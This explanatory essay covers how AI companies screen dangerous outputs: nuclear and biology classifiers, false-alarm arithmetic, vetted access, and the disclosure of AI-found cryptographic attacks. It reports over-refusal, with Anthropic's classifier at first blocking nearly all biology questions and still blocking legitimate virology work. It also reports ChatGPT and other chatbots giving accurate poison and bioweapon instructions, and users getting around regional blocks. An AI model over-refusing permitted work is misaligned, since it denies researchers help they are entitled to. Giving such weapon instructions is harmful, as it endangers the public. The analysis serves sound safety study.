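### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic needed secret knowledge to write its screening rules for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, had that knowledge but could not simply share it.

The two organisations found a partial way around this. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models "in a secure environment" to see what the models would reveal. The agency used the results to draw up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic, which then built a classifier from it. Axios' *Anthropic,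 DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that the classifier was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic.

So the work in the secure setting tested the models. Anthropic's announcement gives no results from that year, and it describes tests of the classifier only on prompts that the company could see. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these prompts for the test, using examples from the NNSA, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Real conversations would have exposed users' private data to a government agency, and realistic examples from the NNSA might have exposed classified information to the company. The NNSA then checked that the classifier's labels were correct.

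The widely reported figure of 96% is the classifier's accuracy, the share of all test prompts that it labelled correctly (96.2%). The classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. If these three figures describe the same set of prompts, nearly three-quarters of that set must have been dangerous. Dangerous prompts make up a much smaller share of real traffic. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, a program that labelled everything harmless would be 99.9999% accurate but useless, because it would miss every dangerous conversation.

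The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because only about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have nearly a one in ten chance of getting through 80 without a mistake. That error rate would be far too high for a chatbot with millions of users.

In real use, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing those events. Another program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. Their prompts were in some respects a better test than the synthetic one, but Anthropic does not say how many they sent or how many the classifier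 missed.

### Why most alarms are false

To illustrate with invented round numbers, suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot each day and one in a million, or 100, is dangerous. A classifier that detects 96% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise 96 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones a day. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, even though the classifier classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly.

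This happens because the base rate, the share of all outputs that are dangerous, is low. Harmless conversations are so much more common that even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false alarms than true ones. Improving detection from 96% to 100% would add four true alarms a day without reducing the false ones, so a developer gains much more by reducing false alarms.

If the company had people check the alarms, and each check took five minutes, it would need over a thousand reviewers working eight-hour days. Each of them would read almost 100 flagged conversations a day and come across a real case about every eleven days. People are bad at spotting cases this rare. After a week of homework questions and thriller plots, a reviewer is likely to dismiss the real case along with the others.

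A second classifier that looks only at flagged conversations makes the job manageable. Assume that it keeps 96% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones:

| | One classifier | Two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per day | 96 | 92 |
| False alarms per day | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Reviewers needed | About 1,040 | About 11 |

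This setup misses four more conversations a day. The company could catch some of these by making the first classifier more sensitive, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, which would be 5.5 million conversations a day in this example.

The calculation assumes that the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first. If the same innocent phrases trigger both, the second will dismiss far fewer than 99% of the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why pairing the probe with a classifier worked best.

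Blocking needs no reviewers, because a program can refuse to answer automatically. But false positives then burden users instead of reviewers. At Anthropic's published rate of 0.05%, a service with 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them. If only 100 of the day's queries were dangerous, nearly all of those refusals would go to people who had done nothing wrong.

The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, about 9,600 of the single classifier's alarms would be real, or nearly one in eleven.

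### Review of accounts

A company can also look for patterns across a user's conversations. Anthropic has said that in normal use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigate them more closely and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

Repeated alarms are better evidence of misuse than a single one, though weaker than they would be if false alarms occurred at random. At a random rate of 0.1%, someone who had one harmless conversation a day would set off a false alarm about every three years, so several in a week would be very suspicious. But the pharmacology student from the start of this section might set off one after another while revising for an exam. A human reviewer who can see the whole history has a good chance of recognising a student, but would have to read a lot of private conversation to do so.

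Review usually happens after the user has received the answer. It can stop the user from getting further help and show the company what its filters missed, but it can't undo what the user has already read.

### Trusted access for vetted users

Developers have begun to offer access with fewer automatic restrictions to people who need sensitive answers in their work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets an organisation apply to use the company's ordinary models for biology. The organisation must prove its identity, show that the applicant is authorised to act for it, and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines, public-health work and supervised teaching.

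Much of the agreement concerns the applicant's own staff. The form asks the organisation to confirm that it has:

- channels for reporting misconduct
- basic controls against misuse by insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access
- a named person responsible for overseeing use of the programme

The organisation must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion, and the customer must cover third-party claims arising from use that breaks the terms.

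OpenAI is therefore relying on a university or drug company to know its own people. That seems sensible, since a laboratory head can judge a doctoral student much better than a classifier can. But the arrangement works only as well as the organisation's internal controls, and an independent researcher has no obvious way to get access.

OpenAI reserves its most capable biology models for a stricter programme. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for drug discovery and related work that was at first open only to qualified business customers in the United States. Customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems. In September 2026 OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. It took a similar approach to cybersecurity with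 GPT-6 Astra, planning to give the model's most advanced capabilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

For legitimate researchers, vetting offers a way around false positives, if they can put up with the paperwork.

### What ChatGPT answered in the summer of 2025

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ChatGPT had given people detailed help with biological weapons and poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the account, which relied on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make them, and OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged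 some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some instructions were simple enough for a high-school student to follow.

Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* adds that the answers included directions for making ricin, a toxin banned by international conventions. It also says the newspaper found most other chatbots, including Claude and Google's Gemini, similarly vulnerable.

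According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding worrying answers after the model's release, yet OpenAI reportedly lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concern is legitimate, and a company with paying customers also has a commercial reason to want fewer refusals.

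OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them before release, and that it can "identify and disrupt" attempts to get harmful biological information. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the safeguards had become "significantly stronger". OpenAI had closed the accounts but had not notified the authorities. It says it notifies them when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm.

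According to this account, the layers that should have stopped the answers failed, but the company still identified the users. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many similar conversations it missed. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day. If 1,000 people had each sent 100 dangerous messages over three months, those would have been roughly one message in two million, so the illustration's one-in-a-million figure is at least not absurd.

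It is also unclear how much the answers increased the danger. Someone with accurate instructions would still have to find materials and do the laboratory work, and Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots for now. None of the reports on the newspaper's findings describes an attack that resulted from these conversations.

US law does not generally require AI companies to report such requests to the authorities, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* points out, so each company decides for itself when to call the police. Because poisoners are rare, a law requiring companies to report every alarm would leave the police to sort through thousands of reports about students and novelists for every one about a poisoner. Requiring companies to report only the cases their human reviewers had confirmed would be much more useful,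 though it would still depend on those reviewers.

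## How have discoveries made by AI been screened before publication?

AI companies have screened discoveries much more slowly than they screen answers, and people have done more of the screening. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, where a new theorem can also give someone a way to read other people's messages.

### Anthropic's results of July 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The other was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or approved a payment. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which are still largely experimental but could one day solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers.

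Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) calls both results substantial advances but says they did not affect any system in use. HAWK was only a candidate in a competition run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US encryption standards. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the new attack covers seven. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on seven rounds. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the target would still have to encrypt an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker.

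Much of the screening was a check for errors. Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Anthropic published the papers with code, including a program that recovers keys for a small version of HAWK. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition the next day. Publishing everything was a fairly easy decision because nobody relied on HAWK yet.

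### The lattice papers of November 2026

In November Anthropic had results on a more sensitive subject, lattice cryptography, found by Claude models it had not released. Lattice cryptography underlies two of the standards that NIST chose in 2024 to protect data from quantum computers. A practical attack on one of the two, ML-KEM, would have been an emergency, because it already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

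Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November and published them on 30 November. It also gave drafts to the US government. CIRG's existence became public only on 29 November. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), the group has 21 members from universities and industry, who serve in a personal capacity. It advises on how to disclose a newly found weakness, tell the people affected and prepare for the next one.

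CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, is mainly about what the results mean for systems in use. Martin pointed out that, as of 1 December, no independent mathematician had checked the proofs. Anthropic had also written them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical reasoning. Lean confirms that a proof supports a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Anthropic said only AI models had checked this.

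Leaving the full check until later is reasonable for the paper that describes an attack. A reviewer can judge the danger by assuming the attack works, and an error in the paper would most likely make the attack less dangerous than assumed. But the other three papers contain results that support the security of lattice cryptography, and an error in one of those could lead people to trust a cipher more than they should.

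### What the main paper shows

Lattice cryptography hides information in equations that are slightly wrong. A computer can easily find the unknown numbers if it has enough exact equations. Adding a small random error to each equation makes the problem extremely hard once there are hundreds of unknowns. Solving it is then much like finding the nearest point to a given location in a lattice, a regular grid of points, in hundreds of dimensions.

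A full set of random equations takes up a lot of space, so ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the matching standard for signatures, use "structured" lattices, in which a fixed pattern generates many equations from a few numbers. This makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern. Anthropic's main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to do so.

The advance is asymptotic, meaning that it concerns how fast the work grows as keys get larger. The work grows roughly exponentially with the older attacks and "quasi-polynomially", which is much slower, with the new one. A method whose work grows more slowly can still take far more steps on smaller keys. As an example with invented formulas, suppose that for a key of size n the old method takes 2 to the power n/4 steps, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³.

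| Key size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ steps | 2⁷²⁹ steps |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁷²⁸ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps |

The new method is faster only for the largest key, where neither method could ever finish. For the smallest key, the new method would take an attacker far more work than the old one.

The real attack has the same weakness. CIRG found that, against the two standards, it needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even at the lowest security levels, it would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. CIRG calls the amount of computation "galactic", a term computer scientists use for algorithms that are better in theory but need far too much computation to run.

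The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. The paper has nothing to do with RSA, the older method that still secures much of the internet.

The result still matters in the longer term. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and says the key question is whether they will reduce the resources needed to break systems people actually use. Justin Drake, a researcher at the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told his followers that "history points to large constants melting", meaning researchers often find ways to reduce resource requirements that at first look absurd. In the announcement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said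 the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

CIRG told organisations to keep adopting the standards that the paper attacks. It reasoned that a quantum computer could break today's older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so waiting would leave data less safe. The group also recommended using the highest security level an application can support and combining methods based on different mathematics. Cloudflare's traffic already has some of this protection, because websites typically pair ML-KEM with an older method.

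### How the rumours spread

Rumours had been building for two weeks before publication, which is about as long as outsiders had had the drafts. According to NPR, researchers heard of the finding after a workshop on lattices at MIT in mid-November. The public rumours soon moved on to RSA:

- On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. He did not know how far to believe them and later struck the comment out. But he was "virtually certain" that the AI companies had something big in cryptography.
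- On 27 November he wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming and that it would not endanger systems in use.
- On 28 November an app developer posted a rumour that an AI company had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a standard size. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.
- On 29 November Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer, posted his link to CIRG's website. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis then said that it was not an announcement and that the group was independent of Anthropic.
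- On the morning of 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency said that its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claim about RSA.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) describes the first and third of these steps and suggests why people believed the story. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had posted AI-assisted proofs of several famous mathematical conjectures. Nobody had verified the proofs, but after them a broken cipher no longer sounded far-fetched. Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026) reports that CIRG's website had a page for a statement that "has not been published yet", which added to the suspense.

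The posts created an attention hazard. None of them explained how to attack anything, but together they told millions of people that AI companies had found something important in cryptography. The German agency spent time on a false claim. Hours before publication, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

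The rumours could also have helped attackers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that hackers might steal a code-breaking algorithm from the AI company that discovered it, and thieves could tell from the rumours which companies to try. Rival researchers learned that lattices might be worth re-examining. Neither did much damage, because the result was harmless in practice and the most popular rumour was about the wrong cipher. If the attack had been practical, the same leak would have alerted criminals during the two weeks that defenders needed to prepare.

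### Praise and complaints

Several cryptographers approved of what Anthropic had done. CIRG welcomed such research by AI companies when they disclose the results responsibly. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist and CIRG member, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break encryption, because a cipher becomes more trustworthy only by surviving such attempts. He had written the day before publication that it is better to find weaknesses before adversaries do.

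The strongest complaint came from Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had obtained a draft. On 1 December he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" about the encryption people rely on. The Block quotes him also asking why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure the public. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) covered his first comments, made shortly before the papers came out. Kobeissi also said that the result did not concern RSA and that he did not believe it affected Bitcoin or Ethereum.

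Others agreed with him. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the AI companies' silence had made the affair "a clown show". In The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, argues that because the result had no immediate implications for online security, Anthropic had "little reason to keep it secret for so long".

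Both sides can be right, because the praise is for testing the ciphers and publishing the results, while Kobeissi and Martin object to the silence beforehand. Murray's objection to the delay itself is less convincing. Anthropic says it tested whether the method could be extended into a practical threat and found it could not, but a company that has just found an attack has good reason to let outside experts look for an extension it missed, and two weeks is not long for that.

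Anthropic's silence is harder to defend. A company might reasonably refuse to comment on any rumour, because if it denied the false ones, people would take "no comment" as confirmation of the true ones. But by the last weekend, Anthropic was about to publish anyway, and Kobeissi's posts showed that someone could rule out a threat to RSA and Bitcoin without giving away the method. One sentence from Anthropic doing so on the Saturday would probably have prevented much of the fear.

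### The government's warning

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American companies working on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies added that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

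The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Late the same day, eight companies said in a joint statement that they strongly supported the government's guidance and wanted organisations to adopt NIST's new standards as soon as possible. Anews' *Major US tech firms back government push for post-quantum encryption* (2026) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

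It is not clear which discoveries the agencies meant. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the agencies spoke of companies in the plural and that the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. In that guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use, but did not say that anyone had broken them. The agencies may have been describing Anthropic's papers loosely, or they may have meant results that the public has not seen.

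That ambiguity caused a second round of worry. Geller (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. The agencies had repeated the mistake of that weekend by announcing that something important existed without saying what it was. They may have had no choice if the details were dangerous, but nobody outside the agencies can tell whether they were.

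### OpenAI's reported restriction

OpenAI reportedly screens earlier, by restricting the questions its own staff can ask its models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* summarises a story in The Information, a technology news site that had seen an internal message from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. In the message, Chen told researchers to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems that could break encryption. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and do more damage than the serious flaws researchers had found in October in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web.

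This account relies on The Information's reporting. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it or released the message. The reporter also said that OpenAI was not ending its work on cryptography. Staff were not to ask the models cryptography questions or use them for their own open-ended research, but work on breaking encryption would continue on a "need to know" basis.

Restricting the question has advantages. If nobody asks it, there is no dangerous result to steal and no draft that could start rumours, and OpenAI doesn't have to judge how bad an attack is. The restriction is also a sensible stopgap for a company that isn't ready to handle a serious discovery.

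But the restriction blocks reassuring results along with dangerous ones. Three of Anthropic's four papers supported the security of lattice cryptography, and a researcher following a rule like Chen's could not have produced any of them. A reviewer who reads a finished result at least knows what is being withheld, but OpenAI cannot tell what it has missed, and someone else may find a weakness first.

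The rule's boundary is also hard to draw, because lattices and prime numbers interested mathematicians long before anyone used them to encrypt messages. A model working on an ordinary problem in number theory could come across an attack that nobody asked for. A list of forbidden topics also becomes an attention hazard once it leaks. The Information's reporter said that lattice cryptography was among the areas Chen had named, and the story appeared on the day Anthropic published its papers.

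### Checking for errors or checking for danger?

OpenAI has treated its results in pure mathematics differently. In October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. It took more care with a 1,147-page proof in Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. A committee of five physicists is holding that proof, for the stated reason of establishing whether it is correct. Nobody has suggested that it is dangerous.

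When a company says it has an important result and a few experts are reading it, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether the experts are checking for errors or for danger. In both cases, everyone else waits. The wait was nearly a month while Anthropic's researchers checked the AES attack, and two weeks while people outside the company considered the lattice papers.

The length of the wait doesn't show why a result is being held back either. At 20 pages a day, which is fast for difficult mathematics, one person would need almost two months to read 1,147 pages once. A company with a dangerous result could therefore say that it was still checking the proof, and nobody could contradict it for a long time. Hinting at danger could also help a company hide doubts about a proof, since danger sounds more impressive than an unfixed mistake. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has done either,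 but both have a commercial interest in seeming to have powerful models.

The subject of a result is weak evidence of whether it was withheld to check for errors or for hazards. A new cipher attack could obviously be dangerous, while a theorem about elementary particles seems much less dangerous. The choice of reviewers is another clue, since five physicists are well placed to find an error in a result about Yang-Mills theory but would be an odd choice to assess a security risk. A Lean proof is better evidence, because once a computer has verified the reasoning, people need only check that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim. A company that kept withholding the proof long after that check would need a reason other than doubt about its correctness.

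Mathematicians have good reason to object to secrecy, even when the motive is innocent. They trust a proof because anyone with the training can check it for mistakes, and a committee's approval is a poor substitute. Five readers may miss an error that a specialist elsewhere would quickly notice.

Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, made a related objection to the AI companies' secrecy in an opinion article ten days before the lattice papers appeared. He argued that the lack of information about how well AI does against widely used ciphers was feeding speculation and could lead people to abandon sound ones. He wanted the companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them, and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. A long list of failed attacks on RSA would have helped answer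 the rumours of that November, but OpenAI can add little to such a list if most of its researchers are not allowed to ask whether RSA can be broken.

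## Why is it hard to tell which outputs are dangerous?

The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice attack could estimate how many operations it needed and show that nobody could carry it out, but few outputs allow such a calculation. To judge a paper on a virus or an answer about a toxin, the screener has to guess what unknown readers might do with it, and well-informed people often disagree.

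### The same text can help and harm

Medicine and weapons often require the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine targets. Another example is the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from toxic components of snake venom. Instructions for isolating those components would be the same for a drug developer and a poisoner.

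Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm.

| Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that affect how it spreads and evades immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more harmful virus | Blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit the group's research papers |
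| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic strain | Someone making such a strain, or a laboratory accident | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| Genes that orthopoxviruses use to disable immune defences | A weakened virus | A virus that keeps or gains those defences | Let Claude draft the whole grant application in about an hour |
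| An atlas of venom toxins and a program to optimise them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Mostly let it through |
| Redesigned toxins | Mainly new medicines | New poisons | Mostly let it through |

The orthopoxvirus case shows the difficulty best. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. The applicants planned to delete one gene and confirm that the virus became weaker in mice. Any reader would learn from the result what the gene does, including a weapons developer, who would know to keep the gene that a vaccine developer would remove. The classifier did not block the work, which was explicitly about weakening a virus.

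Claude Opus 5 wrote the application. When the classifier on Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, blocks a biology question, Opus 5 answers instead. This fallback limits how much help a user gets, but the user evidently still has access to a model that can plan a virology project from start to finish.

Anthropic let the venom and toxin projects through by design. It had built that classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and the people on these projects were scientists working on new compounds.

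The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". Even among these users, whom it had most reason to suspect, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many.

Experts disagreed about the five cases. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who read them before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic did not go that far. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to use the chikungunya research to make a weapon, but that such research at a military institution was concerning.

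Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that nobody could determine from the cases what link, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The pathogens were all current public health threats somewhere in the world, and the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to the Greek article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* (Dnews).

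Much of the argument is about the users' secrecy. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's controls, which Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing critic of risky virus research, thinks conscientious researchers don't do. But anyone in a blocked country has to get around the block to use Claude, including a chemist who only wants help with statistics, so evasion does little to separate dangerous users from harmless ones in the same country. The toxin researcher also told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The block doesn't explain that as easily, though it could be ordinary confidentiality.

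Koblentz said he would want to see a researcher's publications and funding, the institution's affiliations, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A classifier screening a conversation has access to almost none of this. The researcher may not know the work's real purpose either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of those scientists had honestly explained the purpose of an experiment, the answer would have misled a screener.

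A screener that has only the text can err on the side of caution by blocking every borderline case. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology questions. In August 2026 it narrowed its classifier, which cut blocks by about 85% in its tests. The classifier still blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, as well as professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Andersen complained that Claude may refuse even to compare the genomes of two strains of Ebola.

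Anthropic now says that in highly technical dual-use fields a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only trusted users should have access to the strongest biology models. This is the judgement of one company that sells such access, and five cases can't prove it. But Koblentz, who doubts that the cases show a weapons programme, also asks for evidence about the user rather than the text.

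### Experts can disagree with the full paper in front of them

Dangerous information can be hard to identify even with plenty of time. In 2011 and 2012, a panel of experts had months to consider two papers on bird flu, but it changed its mind, and then its members disagreed. A classifier has to decide in a fraction of a second, and more time might not prevent its mistakes.

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few hundred people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily between people. That year, two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

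The US government asked NSABB, the biosecurity board behind the 2007 framework, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the experiments. Its recommendation wasn't binding, but the journals delayed publication while the debate continued.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu researchers and public-health officials, who took the opposite view and wanted both papers published in full after a delay. Health workers watching for a pandemic could use the details, and nobody had a workable way to share them only with the people who needed them.

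The board met again at the end of March. It read revised versions of the papers and heard from the authors and intelligence officials. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The revised papers explained the risks and benefits more clearly. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, though many people had believed the virus was both airborne and deadly in ferrets. The board also heard more about the benefits. Some of the mutations were already appearing in wild viruses, and health agencies could watch for the rest. The board had also learned that its first recommendation was hard to carry out, because a system for sharing the full papers with selected readers faced legal and practical obstacles.

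The reversal can therefore look like a sensible response to new evidence, but board member Michael Osterholm complained afterwards that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. The board split 12 to 6 even though both sides had read the same revised paper and heard the same briefings. Members could agree about what Fouchier had done to the virus and still disagree about who might copy him and whether warning health agencies was worth the risk.

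Later events have not shown which side was right. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, but that would be the expected result whether publication was safe or carried a small chance of an enormous disaster. Wain-Hobson still objects that such recipes have been online for 14 years.

Whether an output is judged dangerous also depends on who reviews it. In *Science*'s coverage of the Anthropic cases, people with security and public-health backgrounds tended to see the danger, while academics played it down. The flu researchers in Geneva were likewise more willing to publish than the biosecurity board was at first. Each group has its own knowledge and bias. Virologists know which experiments are routine but have an interest in being left alone, while security officials know about weapons programmes but will be blamed if they miss one.

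Even if experts agree that AI increases the general risk, a screener still has to judge how much a particular answer adds to it, which is much harder. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic, warned that people may be overestimating how useful today's models are for misusing biology.

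It is also unclear what holds attackers back. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. If attacks are rare mainly because skilled people seldom want to kill anyone, then giving a detailed answer to an unskilled person is more dangerous than giving it to a working virologist. If the main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, even a good written answer may not help a novice much.

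### Harmless pieces can add up

Information that is harmless in separate pieces can be dangerous in combination. The government raised this compilation problem in its case against *The Progressive*. A screener who doesn't see all the pieces together may miss the danger.

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, US officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals a connection that meets the usual test for secrecy and that the separate items don't reveal. Suppose a military base orders extra fuel, cancels all leave and requests maps of a desert. Any one of these facts would reveal little, but someone who knew all three could guess that troops were about to leave and where they were going. The official who classifies such a collection has to explain when the pieces become secret and when they don't, so that people can keep using them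 separately.

Courts have accepted similar reasoning, often called the mosaic theory. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions that had worked on a secret programme, partly because a foreign intelligence service can piece together details that look trivial on their own. The legal scholar David Pozen objected in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that this argument is very hard to disprove. An agency can claim that almost any fact might be revealing when combined with others. An AI company could refuse almost any question about chemistry on the same grounds.

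Reviewers cannot feasibly check every combination of harmless facts in advance. A thousand facts can form about 166 million different groups of three, which would take one reviewer more than five years to check at one group per second without stopping. A chatbot can draw on far more than a thousand facts.

The rule for official secrets also assumes that somebody has put the collection together and can show it to a classification officer. A classifier can examine the result when a chatbot combines the information in a single answer, but if the user combines answers from many conversations, no single output contains the dangerous combination.

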